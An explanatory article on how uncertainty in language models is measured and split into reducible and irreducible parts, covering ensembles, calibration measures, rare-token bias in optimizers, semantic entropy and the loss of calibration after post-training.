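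A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits and almost no epiplexity, because there is nothing to learn. A string that endlessly repeats 01 has very little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that a secure generator's output resembles the coin tosses, with time-bounded entropy almost equal to its full length and epiplexity close to constant. In the example, the million bits of output contain 256 bits of uncertainty for an unlimited predictor and nearly a million for a practical one. Running a fixed program on a random seed can therefore greatly increase time-bounded entropy, although it can never increase Shannon entropy.

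Their experiments with cellular automata show the difference between noise and structure. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a fixed rule updates each cell at every step based on its value and those of its two neighbours. Language models were given a random starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. The starting row determines the answer, so the conditional entropy is zero for every rule. Under one rule, the models quickly learned to predict the result. Under a second, rule 30, they made no progress. Under a third, rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the researchers used more compute, and the models learned the most structure.

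In another experiment, the researchers hid some of the starting cells from the model and used only four steps of rule 30. With *h* hidden cells, the loss eventually settled at *h* bits, the amount of missing information. But the computing needed to reach that level grew exponentially with *h*, as if the model had to try every possible combination. Until the model had enough computing, its loss therefore included both uncertainty that revealing the hidden cells would have removed and uncertainty that further training would have removed.

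No one can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity and time-bounded entropy with neural networks. A simple estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve during training and the final loss. This was usually several times higher than a more rigorous estimate, though both estimates ranked datasets similarly. On web text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information. The estimate of time-bounded entropy is the loss of the best model they could train within the time limit, so it doesn't show how much a much larger computer could reduce that loss.

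### Can text be harder to predict than to write?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can require more intelligence than writing it. He was replying to some people's claim that language models could never become more capable than humans because they only learn to imitate human text. One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer only has to choose two primes and multiply them, but a predictor sees the product first and must factor it.

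If each entry lists the product of two random 1,024-bit primes and then the primes themselves, an unlimited predictor that has seen the product has just 1 bit of uncertainty left, about which prime comes first. A predictor that can't factor such a large number has about 1,000 bits of uncertainty about the first prime, but can then find the second by division. If each entry listed the primes first, any predictor that can multiply would know the product. The total Shannon entropy is the same in either order, but Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that time-bounded entropy can depend on the order.

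Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to ordinary text. A scientific paper reports results that the researchers did not know in advance, and a news story may describe an event no one could have foreseen. A person may spend an hour writing a rap verse that the model must predict one word at a time. Someone asked to invent random words might say "mongo", and a sufficiently powerful mind that had read everything this person had ever posted might have given that word a probability of 20%. Finzi and colleagues quote a similar example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name in a detective story, a model has to work it out from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer first and then invented the clues.

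The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the ideal solution to a task is a poor guide to what a limited system will learn. People who try to predict lottery numbers don't get any better at it. Likewise, a predictor with limited computing power would do better to use little of it on someone's random mistakes or invented words, because the same computation would reduce its loss more elsewhere.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, compared next-word prediction to a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of the time is unimpressive, because random play does as well. Christiano added that language models may get much of their ability from copying the steps of human reasoning,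 even if a perfect predictor wouldn't need to.

In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky said he had only meant to refute the claim that imitation limits models to human ability. Kulveit and Christiano both accept that conclusion, and the list of primes is enough to establish it. But the example doesn't show how much of the loss on ordinary text comes from a lack of computation, since very little text resembles a list of primes. Scientific results and news events may also be unpredictable at any level of intelligence because the context lacks the necessary information.

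### One distribution can hide either kind

Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. For the first toss of either coin, the best prediction is 50% heads, with 1 bit of entropy. This uncertainty is aleatoric for the fair coin but epistemic for the other, because anyone who inspected the second coin would know the result. The difference appears only in predictions about more than one toss. The probability of two heads in a row is 25% with the fair coin but 50% with the other.

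A language model's next-token distribution has the same ambiguity. If it gives several names similar probabilities, the context may leave the name open, or the model may have failed to learn something that would settle it. Checking the probabilities against frequencies doesn't solve the problem, because even a model that ignores the context can be calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues show that if $q_X$ is a calibrated model's prediction in context *X*, its average entropy is

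$$H(Y\mid X)+I(Y;X\mid q_X)$$

The first term is the irreducible loss. The second is the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the prediction. The average entropy gives only their sum.

Researchers often try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by training an ensemble of models, which may differ only in their random starting values, and comparing their predictions. The entropy of the averaged prediction equals the average entropy of the members' predictions plus a term that measures their disagreement. If two models both give heads a probability of 50%, the averaged prediction has 1 bit of entropy, all of it from the members' own uncertainty. If one model gives heads 90% and the other gives it 10%, the averaged prediction still has 1 bit, but each member's prediction has only 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits come from disagreement. Researchers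 usually interpret the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty and the rest as aleatoric.

This interpretation fails when all the members have the same weakness. For example, an ensemble of models too small to multiply long numbers might all assign a probability of 10% to every possible digit in the middle of a product. Because their predictions are identical, the usual method would classify all 3.32 bits of uncertainty as aleatoric, even though the numbers being multiplied fully determine the digit.

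### Errors that all the members share

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how this problem changes as models grow. They divided the reducible loss into a part that an ensemble can detect and a part that it can't:

$$\bar L-E=(\bar L-L_{\text{pool}})+(L_{\text{pool}}-E)$$

Here $\bar L$ is the members' average loss, $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss of their combined prediction, and *E* is the irreducible loss. The first difference, $\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}$, is the visible part, which the researchers call the spread. It is zero if the members always agree. The second, $L_{\text{pool}} - E$, is the invisible part, which remains after combining the members' predictions and includes the errors they all share.

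In both the public models and the researchers' own character-level models, the two parts of the loss shrank as the models grew, but the invisible part shrank faster. The fitted curves imply these reductions for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters:

| Models | Fall in visible part | Fall in invisible part |
|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 31% | 42% |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 30% | 45% |
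| Qwen | 24% | 47% |
| Delphi | 37% | 53% |
| Character-level models | 17% | 32% |

Larger models disagree less with each other, but their disagreement reveals a larger share of the error that better prediction could remove. That share depends on the estimate of how much error even a perfect predictor would have, and under some plausible estimates it grows only slowly with model size.

The researchers also tested whether disagreement identifies the contexts where a model can improve most. They used a stronger model in place of the unknown true distribution. Among the larger public models, disagreement predicted the remaining error better than a single model's entropy did. This is evidence that ensembles provide information that one distribution lacks. However, the stronger model may share some of the ensemble's errors, and the test cannot detect those.

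Training several large models separately takes a lot of compute, so researchers often start from one partly trained model and continue training several copies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that these copies disagree much less than independently trained models would. Copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the spread that independent models would have, and their formula predicts a loss of 82% for copies that separate with a tenth of the training left. Another method uses less compute by training only small additions to a shared model, but it reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four. Rewarding the models for disagreeing increased the spread, but mostly by making each model worse.

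Disagreement can also fail for a reason unrelated to the size of the models. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, imagines two types of question. The answers to the first type are fair coin tosses. The answer to the second type is always the same hidden bit, 0 or 1, but the training data contains only questions of the first type. A model that faces a question of the second type has 1 bit of uncertainty. None of it is aleatoric, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the answer. No amount of the same training data would reduce this uncertainty, but a single example of the second type would remove it.

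This contradicts a common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that disappears with enough data. Young argues that the definition must specify which data. If one training example in a million were of the second type, more of the same data would eventually help, but only after on the order of a million examples.

An ensemble can miss this uncertainty completely. If every model learns the best prediction the data allows, they all give the hidden bit a 50% chance of being 1, so they do not disagree. In one of Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell about a thousandfold while the true value stayed the same. If training instead does not determine the models' answers to unfamiliar questions, their disagreement depends on their random starting values, and a developer can make it larger or smaller by changing a setting.

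Other critics doubt that two categories are enough. According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), researchers have used "aleatoric" for the entropy of the data, for the uncertainty that a model would have after unlimited training, and for the average entropy of an ensemble's members. These can be very different, and the last is at best an estimate of the second. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which supposedly aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic scores did, although this task should test epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic scores also predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric scores did.

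*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes defining uncertainty as the loss that someone facing a decision expects from the best available choice, given their current beliefs. This is the entropy if the task is to state probabilities under log loss, and the variance if the task is to estimate a number under squared error. The reducible part is how much the person expects new data to lower this loss, so its size depends on which data they could obtain.

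## Why do next-token probabilities tend to match real frequencies?

Probabilities are calibrated when they match real frequencies. For example, if a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, are well calibrated on ordinary web pages, although no one builds calibration into them. The usual explanation is that training lowers log loss, and correcting poor calibration is an easy way to lower it further.

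*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a base model's probabilities match how often a token comes next, not how often a statement is true. If most people who begin a certain sentence finish it with a popular myth, a calibrated model gives the myth a high probability.

### From the top choice to the whole distribution

Calibration can be defined more or less strictly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with a rain forecaster, an example inspired by the statistician Philip Dawid. At a minimum, the average forecast should equal the fraction of rainy days. One could also require this for the days when the forecast was above some threshold. Dawid required that, for every value *t*, it rains on a fraction *t* of the days when the forecast is *t*.

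A language model forecasts a whole vocabulary at once, which allows several versions of Dawid's requirement. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Full-ECE*, discuss three of them, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a fourth, which is the strictest:

- **Top choice:** when the most likely token has a probability of 70%, it comes next 70% of the time.
- **Pooled:** of all the tokens that receive a probability of 5%, in any context, 5% come next.
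- **Token by token:** the same is true of each token separately, so that "blue" comes next in 5% of the contexts where "blue" has a probability of 5%.
- **Whole distribution:** whenever the model outputs a particular distribution, the tokens that follow have exactly that distribution.

Suppose a model always gives "clear" 40%, "blue" 30% and "green" 30%, while the true frequencies are 40%, 35% and 25%. Its top choice is calibrated, and so are its pooled probabilities, because the two tokens at 30% come next 30% of the time on average. But its probability for "blue" is too low and its probability for "green" is too high, so the model fails the two stricter tests.

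The strictest version of calibration is the hardest to check, because a model with 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary rarely outputs the same distribution twice. That leaves almost no repeated predictions to compare with real frequencies. Even checking token by token is difficult, because many tokens are rare. In a test set of 5,000 sentences, Liu and colleagues found that 30% of the vocabulary never appeared and another 41% appeared at most ten times.

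### Measuring calibration

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into *M* bins by the probability of the top choice, and compares the average probability in each bin with the fraction of predictions that were right:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m-\text{confidence}_m\big|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin *m*, and *N* is the total. This is an invented example with 1,000 predictions:

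| Probability of top choice | Predictions | Average probability | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | 200 | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| 25–50% | 200 | 40% | 41% | 1 point |
| 50–75% | 300 | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 75–100% | 300 | 95% | 94% | 1 point |

The ECE is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.9 percentage points. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average probability on the horizontal axis and its fraction of correct predictions on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The third bin's point, at 70% and 60%, lies below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence.

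ECE has several weaknesses, some of which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) review in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. It depends on the choice of bins. With a single bin, the ECE in the example would be only 2.7 points, because overconfidence in some predictions would cancel underconfidence in others. Small samples inflate it, because chance makes the gaps larger and taking absolute values keeps them from cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 50%, the typical gap is about 4 points. A model can also get a perfect score without being informative. In the example, 58.8% of the predictions were right, so a model that made the same top choices and gave each a probability of 58.8% would have an ECE of zero.

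Standard ECE also ignores every token except the most likely one. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) warned that treating each probability in the vocabulary as a separate prediction doesn't solve this. At most nine tokens can have probabilities above 10%, so an average over 100,000 tokens mostly measures tokens that were never likely to appear. Liu and colleagues instead pool all tokens with similar probabilities and add up the gaps between probability and frequency per prediction, without dividing by the size of the vocabulary. This measure depends much less on the number of bins than the token-by-token one. It fell steadily during the training of Baichuan-2 7B, a Chinese model, so the model's calibration improved.

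### Why log loss rewards the true probabilities

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Log loss is proper because its expected value equals the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, and the divergence is zero only when the model's distribution matches the true one.

Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believed in a 70% chance would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Squaring the distance gives the Brier score, which is also proper.

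Log loss is a proper score, so a model with the lowest possible log loss would be perfectly calibrated. But real models have losses well above that minimum, and a proper score alone does not guarantee that an imperfect model is calibrated.

### Errors that are easy to correct

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give a more realistic argument in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* They consider corrections that depend only on the model's probability and not on the context, such as "whenever the model gives 70%, change it to 60%". They prove that, for yes-or-no predictions under a strictly proper score, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such correction would lower its expected loss.

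If a model is calibrated, an event happens in 70% of the cases where the model gives it a probability of 70%. Since 70% is the best number for those cases, changing it can't lower the loss. If the model is not calibrated, replacing each probability it gives with the event's actual frequency in those cases lowers the loss.

Take the third bin of the example, treating all 300 predictions as exactly 70%. The loss from predicting whether the top choice is right is

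$$-0.6\log_2 0.7-0.4\log_2 0.3=1.004\text{ bits}$$

That is slightly worse than the 1 bit from always saying 50%. Changing 70% to 60% reduces the loss to 0.971 bits. With a full vocabulary, the correction lowers the top token to 60% and multiplies every other probability by 4/3, so the total is still 1. The loss again falls by 0.033 bits per prediction.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to language models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using the same figures of 70% and 60%. They argue that training should leave no such "easy wins". They also prove that predictions with any number of options are calibrated exactly when no such correction would improve them.

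*Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes a related argument about groups of texts. Let *A* be all the texts to which the model gives a probability above some threshold. Write $\hat p(A)$ for the total probability that the model gives them and $p(A)$ for their true share. Multiplying the model's probabilities for these texts by *s*, and rescaling everything so that the total is 1, changes the loss to

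$$L(s)=L(1)-p(A)\ln s+\ln\big(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(A)\big)$$

At *s* = 1 the slope is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$. If the model gives these texts a total probability of 30% and their true share is 25%, the slope is 0.05, so making *s* slightly smaller lowers the loss. If training has reached a local minimum and the model could have made this adjustment, the difference must be zero. This condition covers only one threshold, so it is weaker than requiring a low ECE.

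Real models are at best approximately calibrated, so Błasiok and colleagues also relate the size of the error to the size of the possible saving. They allow only gradual corrections, which treat similar probabilities similarly, and define a smooth calibration error that is zero only for perfect calibration. For log loss, they prove that

$$2\,\text{error}^2\le\text{possible saving in nats}\le 4\,\text{error}$$

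If no gradual correction can lower the loss by more than 0.0002 nats, the error is at most 0.01. Because the reduction scales roughly with the square of the error, correcting small errors barely lowers the training loss. When the real frequency is 60%, correcting a prediction of 70% lowers the loss by 0.033 bits, but correcting a prediction of 61% lowers it by only 0.0003 bits.

### Where the argument can fail

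The argument assumes that the model can make the correction. Logistic regression, an older statistical method, often can't. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which the true probability rises in steps, from 0 to 50% to 100%. Logistic regression can fit only a smooth S-shaped curve, so it gives probabilities above and below 50% to cases where the true probability is exactly 50%. A correction would help, but no S-shaped curve can include it. Deep neural networks can represent many such corrections with a few extra layers.

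Training must also find the correction. Błasiok and colleagues prove that it will if it reaches the lowest possible sum of the loss and a complexity penalty, and if corrections add little complexity. Ordinary training has no such guarantee, and they call their explanation of why it might still find the correction speculative.

A third assumption is that lowering the loss on the training text also lowers it on new text. A model that sees the same examples many times can memorise them and become overconfident on new ones. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier image classifiers were poorly calibrated. Large language models see much of their training text only once, so the two losses stay close.

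Even then, the argument only covers text like the training text, and only on average across all of it. Suppose that 5% of the predictions made at 80% are about chess games, and that 42% of those are right, compared with 82% of the others. Overall, 80% are right, so the model looks calibrated, but its probabilities for chess are far too high. A correction based only on the probability can't fix this, because it changes every 80% prediction in the same way, whether or not it is about chess.

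### Calibration is not knowledge

Suppose that a certain word comes next 90% of the time in half of all contexts and 10% of the time in the other half. A forecaster who can't tell these contexts apart should always say 50%. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has a log loss of 1 bit. A forecaster who can tell them apart says 90% or 10%, is equally well calibrated, and has a loss of only 0.47 bits. Someone who can tell them apart but exaggerates, saying 99% or 1%, is badly calibrated and still does better than the forecaster who always says 50%:

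| Forecast | Floor | Missed information | Calibration error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The same three parts make up the loss of any language model. To see this, start with a model whose whole distribution is calibrated, and group together all the contexts *X* in which it outputs the same distribution *q*. By the definition of calibration, the next tokens in that group have the distribution *q*, so their average surprisal is

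$$-\sum_y q(y)\log_2 q(y)=H(q)$$

Averaging over all the groups shows that the model's log loss equals its average entropy. It is also the uncertainty about the next token *Y* for someone who sees only the model's prediction, $H(Y\mid q_X)$. This exceeds the floor by the information in the context that the prediction misses:

$$L=H(Y\mid q_X)=H(Y\mid X)+I(Y;X\mid q_X)$$

Let $c(q)$ be the actual distribution of next tokens in the contexts where the model outputs $q$. If the model is not calibrated, its loss also includes the average KL divergence from $c(q_X)$ to $q_X$. This is the calibration error in the table, and it is the most that a correction based only on the predictions could lower the loss.

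### Evidence from base models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues looked for this kind of saving in 45 public models from four families, using 96 of the web pages from August 2026. They left the models unchanged and fitted corrections that took only the predictions as input. They fitted each correction on some of the pages, scored it on others, and then swapped the pages. Each model made about 90,000 predictions.

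The simplest correction changed the top token's probability using a formula with two adjustable parameters, then rescaled the other probabilities so that the total stayed 1. It lowered the loss by at most 0.044%, and for one model it raised the loss slightly. Adjusting the temperature, which makes every distribution sharper or flatter, also barely lowered the loss, so the models were neither generally overconfident nor generally underconfident. More flexible corrections, which could change each token's probability separately, lowered the loss by at most about 0.33%, for a Pythia model with only 70 million parameters. For Qwen2.5-72B, the largest reduction was about 0.02%.

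These gains are tiny even compared with the part of the loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. Qwen2.5-72B's loss on recent web pages was about 0.11 bits per character above the estimated floor, and the best correction removed roughly a thousandth of that excess. This test suggests that nearly all of the excess comes from information that the model missed.

The test can't rule out larger calibration errors, because a better correction might reduce the loss more. Such a correction is hard to fit for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. A larger correction network, trained without safeguards against overfitting, raised one Pythia model's loss by 0.24 bits per character. The researchers' own character-level models are a better test because they choose among only 256 options. Flexible corrections to these models recovered less than 1% of the estimated excess.

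The ECE of the top choice was also low, at 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points for the Pythia models and 0.6 to 1.3 for the Qwen models. Among the Qwen2.5 models, it was clearly lower for the 72-billion-parameter model than for the smallest, but not clearly different from that of the 14-billion-parameter model.

Qwen3 8B may be an exception. Its average entropy was lower than its log loss in tests by Scheibner and colleagues, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found almost nothing to correct in the base version. The studies used different web pages, and Scheibner and colleagues used longer contexts. They may also have tested the post-trained version, which would explain the difference, because post-training often makes models overconfident.

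All of this evidence concerns text that people wrote. When a model continues its own output, an unlikely token can disrupt its later predictions and raise their entropy, according to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025).

The models had not seen these web pages before, but they had trained on similar ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested models on chess games, folk tunes, chemical formulas and mathematical proofs, where separately trained models sometimes disagreed several times as much as on web pages. The researchers did not report calibration on these other texts, so it is unclear how far the good calibration on web pages extends to them.

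Public evidence about the leading commercial models is also limited. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that its base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed reports on nine more recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

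### Rare tokens

Averages over web text provide little information about rare tokens, for which the training method itself can cause an error. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyses Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a model's parameters, and RMSProp, a simpler related method.

A model gives each token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes a rare token's score up a lot when the token appears and down slightly each time it doesn't. If the optimizer just adds up these pushes, they balance when the token's probability equals its frequency. But the optimizers Adam and RMSProp divide each push by the recent size of the pushes on that score. This size jumps when the token appears, which weakens the upward push, and shrinks while the token is absent, which strengthens the downward ones, so the score settles too low.

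For RMSProp and a token that appears at regular intervals, Kar derived the approximate ratio of the final probability to the true frequency:

$$\frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}$$

Here *κ* is the number of training steps between a token's appearances, divided by the number of steps over which the method averages the size of the pushes. With a common setting, this average covers about 20 steps. A token that appears every 20 steps gets about 77% of its true probability, and one that appears every 200 steps gets about 3%. Training more slowly doesn't correct this, because it shrinks the upward and downward pushes equally.

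Kar also trained small language models on artificial text with known probabilities. With Adam and the same setting, the models typically predicted rare tokens at about 7% of their true frequency. Averaging over 1,000 steps instead of 20 almost eliminated the bias. The argument about easy corrections doesn't cover this case because it applies only if training stops where the loss can't easily fall further, and Adam can settle elsewhere.

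The effect is probably small in large base models. They process millions of tokens at each step, so nearly every token in the vocabulary appears often enough to keep the bias small. With 4 million tokens per step, *κ* exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 80 million. Kar considers it an open question whether the bias is measurable in a large model. The bias could matter more in later training, which often uses much less text per step.

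Rare combinations of common tokens may be a larger problem. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) describes experiments with artificial languages in which the researchers knew the true probability of every sequence. The models underestimated the probability of well-formed sequences, especially rare ones, and overestimated the probability of ill-formed sequences.

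### A test against people's guesses

One recent result appears to contradict the evidence for good calibration. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) used 3,085 sentence beginnings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a", for which at least 100 people each had supplied the next word. Pythia 2.8B gave words chosen by 75% of people a probability of only about 25%. The model still gave people's words too little probability when the researchers left out every word that no one had suggested. Larger Pythia models matched people's answers better, but Jacobs and Grobol describe the shortfall as miscalibration.

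People's guesses differ from the words that actually come next in text, though, as Ilia and Aziz's experiment also suggested. A writer might well continue with "large" or "new", but someone asked to guess the next word is more likely to say "hive" or "swarm".

The researchers also sorted the words by how many people chose them, while a calibration test sorts them by the model's probability. The two methods can give different results even if people's answers match the true frequencies perfectly. The forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, but gives only 50% to words that follow 90% of the time. Giving too little probability to the most predictable words can therefore result from missing information, and does not by itself show that the model is poorly calibrated.

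## Does a model's confidence in an answer match how often it is right?

Base models' probabilities for the next token are well calibrated on ordinary web text. But someone who asks a model a question usually wants to know how likely the answer is to be right. The token probabilities don't show this directly, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. For the capital of France, a model might give a probability of 50% to "Paris", 30% to "It's Paris" and 15% to "The capital of France is Paris". No single wording has more than 50%, although together they give Paris 95%. The probability of the first token doesn't show it either, because an answer that starts with "It's" could name any city.

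### Counting meanings instead of wordings

The usual remedy is to ask the same question several times and group the answers that mean the same thing. The share of the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. The entropy of the groups is the semantic entropy, a measure that Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, credit to Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar:

$$H_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c)$$

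Here *c* runs over the different meanings. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of Australia ten times:

| Answer | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 3 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 2 | Canberra |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 1 | Canberra |
| "Sydney" | 2 | Sydney |
| "It's Sydney" | 1 | Sydney |
| "Melbourne" | 1 | Melbourne |

If every wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 2.45 bits. Grouped by meaning, the answers have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, so the semantic entropy is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 1.30 bits. The other 1.15 bits are uncertainty about how to phrase the answer. The semantic confidence is 60%, but this estimate has a typical error of about 15 percentage points with ten samples, and about 7 with 50.

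A person, or more often another language model, has to decide which answers mean the same thing. This is easy for city names but harder for answers that partly agree, such as "1912" and "just before the First World War". *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a valid answer may also be marked wrong because it is missing from the list of accepted ones, which makes a model look more overconfident than it is.

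A model may also spread its answers differently depending on how a question is worded, such as whether it is asked who followed Arthur Balfour as British prime minister or who succeeded him. If it always gives one answer to the first wording and a different answer to the second, it will look certain when only one wording is used. Cox and colleagues therefore divided their samples among several paraphrases of each question. This made the measured uncertainty a better guide to which answers were wrong, without reducing accuracy.

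### How calibration can carry over from tokens to answers

Training rewards a base model for predicting tokens, so it isn't obvious that its semantic confidence should match how often it is right. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why it might by extending the argument about easy corrections from tokens to meanings. A model that is right only 60% of the time when its semantic confidence is 70% should make its top answer less likely. But the model writes one token at a time, so it would have to start adjusting its probabilities at the first token, before the wording of the answer is fixed.

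Let *g* be the probability that an answer will end up meaning "Paris" once a particular token has been added. To multiply the probability of every "Paris" answer by *s*, the model must multiply the probability of each possible next token by

$$1-(1-s)\,g$$

and then rescale the results to add up to 1. Lowering "Paris" from 70% to 60% requires *s* = 9/14. Suppose the first token can be "Paris", which settles the matter (*g* = 1), "Lyon", which rules Paris out (*g* = 0), or "It's", which leaves the chance of Paris at 70%. After rescaling, "Paris" loses a seventh of its probability, "Lyon" gains a third and "It's" stays the same. If the model does begin with "It's", it must make the same adjustment at the next token. It can do all this only if it can estimate where each token will lead.

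The paper's main claim is therefore that a base model should be semantically calibrated on questions like those in its training text if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. It doesn't need to be able to identify the correct answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated if and only if it has no helpful corrections left to make, including when answers are grouped by meaning. They also proved that if the model has the values of *g*, a small addition to its network can make the correction. It is still a conjecture that training finds every correction that is easy to learn. The best theoretical support is an earlier proof that if small networks can represent the corrections, then those corrections cannot improve the best network in a family of slightly larger ones. The argument also needs this to hold for each set of test questions, not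 just on average over the training text.

They tested the claim in more than 650 experiments with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four collections, two of math problems and two of factual questions. They drew 50 answers to each question, asking for one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or written reasoning followed by an answer (chain-of-thought).

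Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. This was true even of models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were not better calibrated. A small model is wrong more often than a large one, but its answers also vary more.

Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning. The most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts were wrong. If 60% of the attempts at each problem are right, the semantic confidence is 60% and the accuracy of the most common answer is 100%. This fits the theory, since a model that has to work through a problem can't predict its answer beforehand. This kind of miscalibration doesn't matter to someone who needs only the most common answer.

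As a more direct test, the researchers trained small additions to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, without any reasoning, the models' own answers to school mathematics problems. Calibration was better where the answers were easier to predict. This supports the claim, but the test used only one family of models and one set of problems, and part of the correlation could come from other differences between direct answers and written reasoning. The theory also doesn't cover questions designed around popular misconceptions, where the training text favours the wrong answer.

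### What post-training changes

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it to imitate example replies or by rewarding replies that people approve of or that pass automatic checks. OpenAI's 2023 report showed that GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became much less so after reinforcement learning.

Rewarding only correct answers can make a model overconfident, because a model with a single guess scores best by always giving the most likely answer. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time, and that answer has a 60% chance of being right. Training pushes the model towards giving that answer every time. Its semantic confidence approaches 100%, but the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

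Imitation training uses log loss and doesn't create this pressure. Nakkiran and colleagues found results consistent with this when they compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base and imitation-trained versions were better calibrated than the third, which was poorly calibrated. Its developers had also trained it with DPO, which teaches a model to favour the preferred reply in each of many pairs. Many of the other assistants in the study were overconfident too.

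Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the change in six recent open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They also tested the assistants with and without the chat format, the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. The calibration errors, in percentage points, cover the probabilities of all four options:

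| Model | Base | Assistant, no chat format | Assistant, chat format | Accuracy, base to chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 63% to 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 74% to 79% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 68% to 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 81% to 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 49% to 58% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 73% to 74% |

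Every assistant was more accurate than its base model but worse calibrated. Post-training added 13.1 points to the average calibration error, and the chat format added another 2.7. After post-training, the larger model in each family was better calibrated than the smaller one, but in the chat format even the best-calibrated assistant had a larger error than any base model.

### Asking a model how sure it is

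Most chatbot users never see the model's token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish these from the confidence written in its answers and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated in one of these ways and badly calibrated in another, so well-calibrated token probabilities are only weak evidence that the "90% sure" a user reads is reliable.

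Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the same six models rate each MMLU option separately, as a percentage. The average calibration error was about 61 points for the assistants in chat format and 39 for the base models. These figures are high partly because three of every four options are wrong, so a model that rates every option at 80% has an error of 55 points. The researchers also asked whether each option was correct and used the probability of the word "true" as the model's confidence. This gave average errors of about 29 points for the assistants and 10 for the base models.

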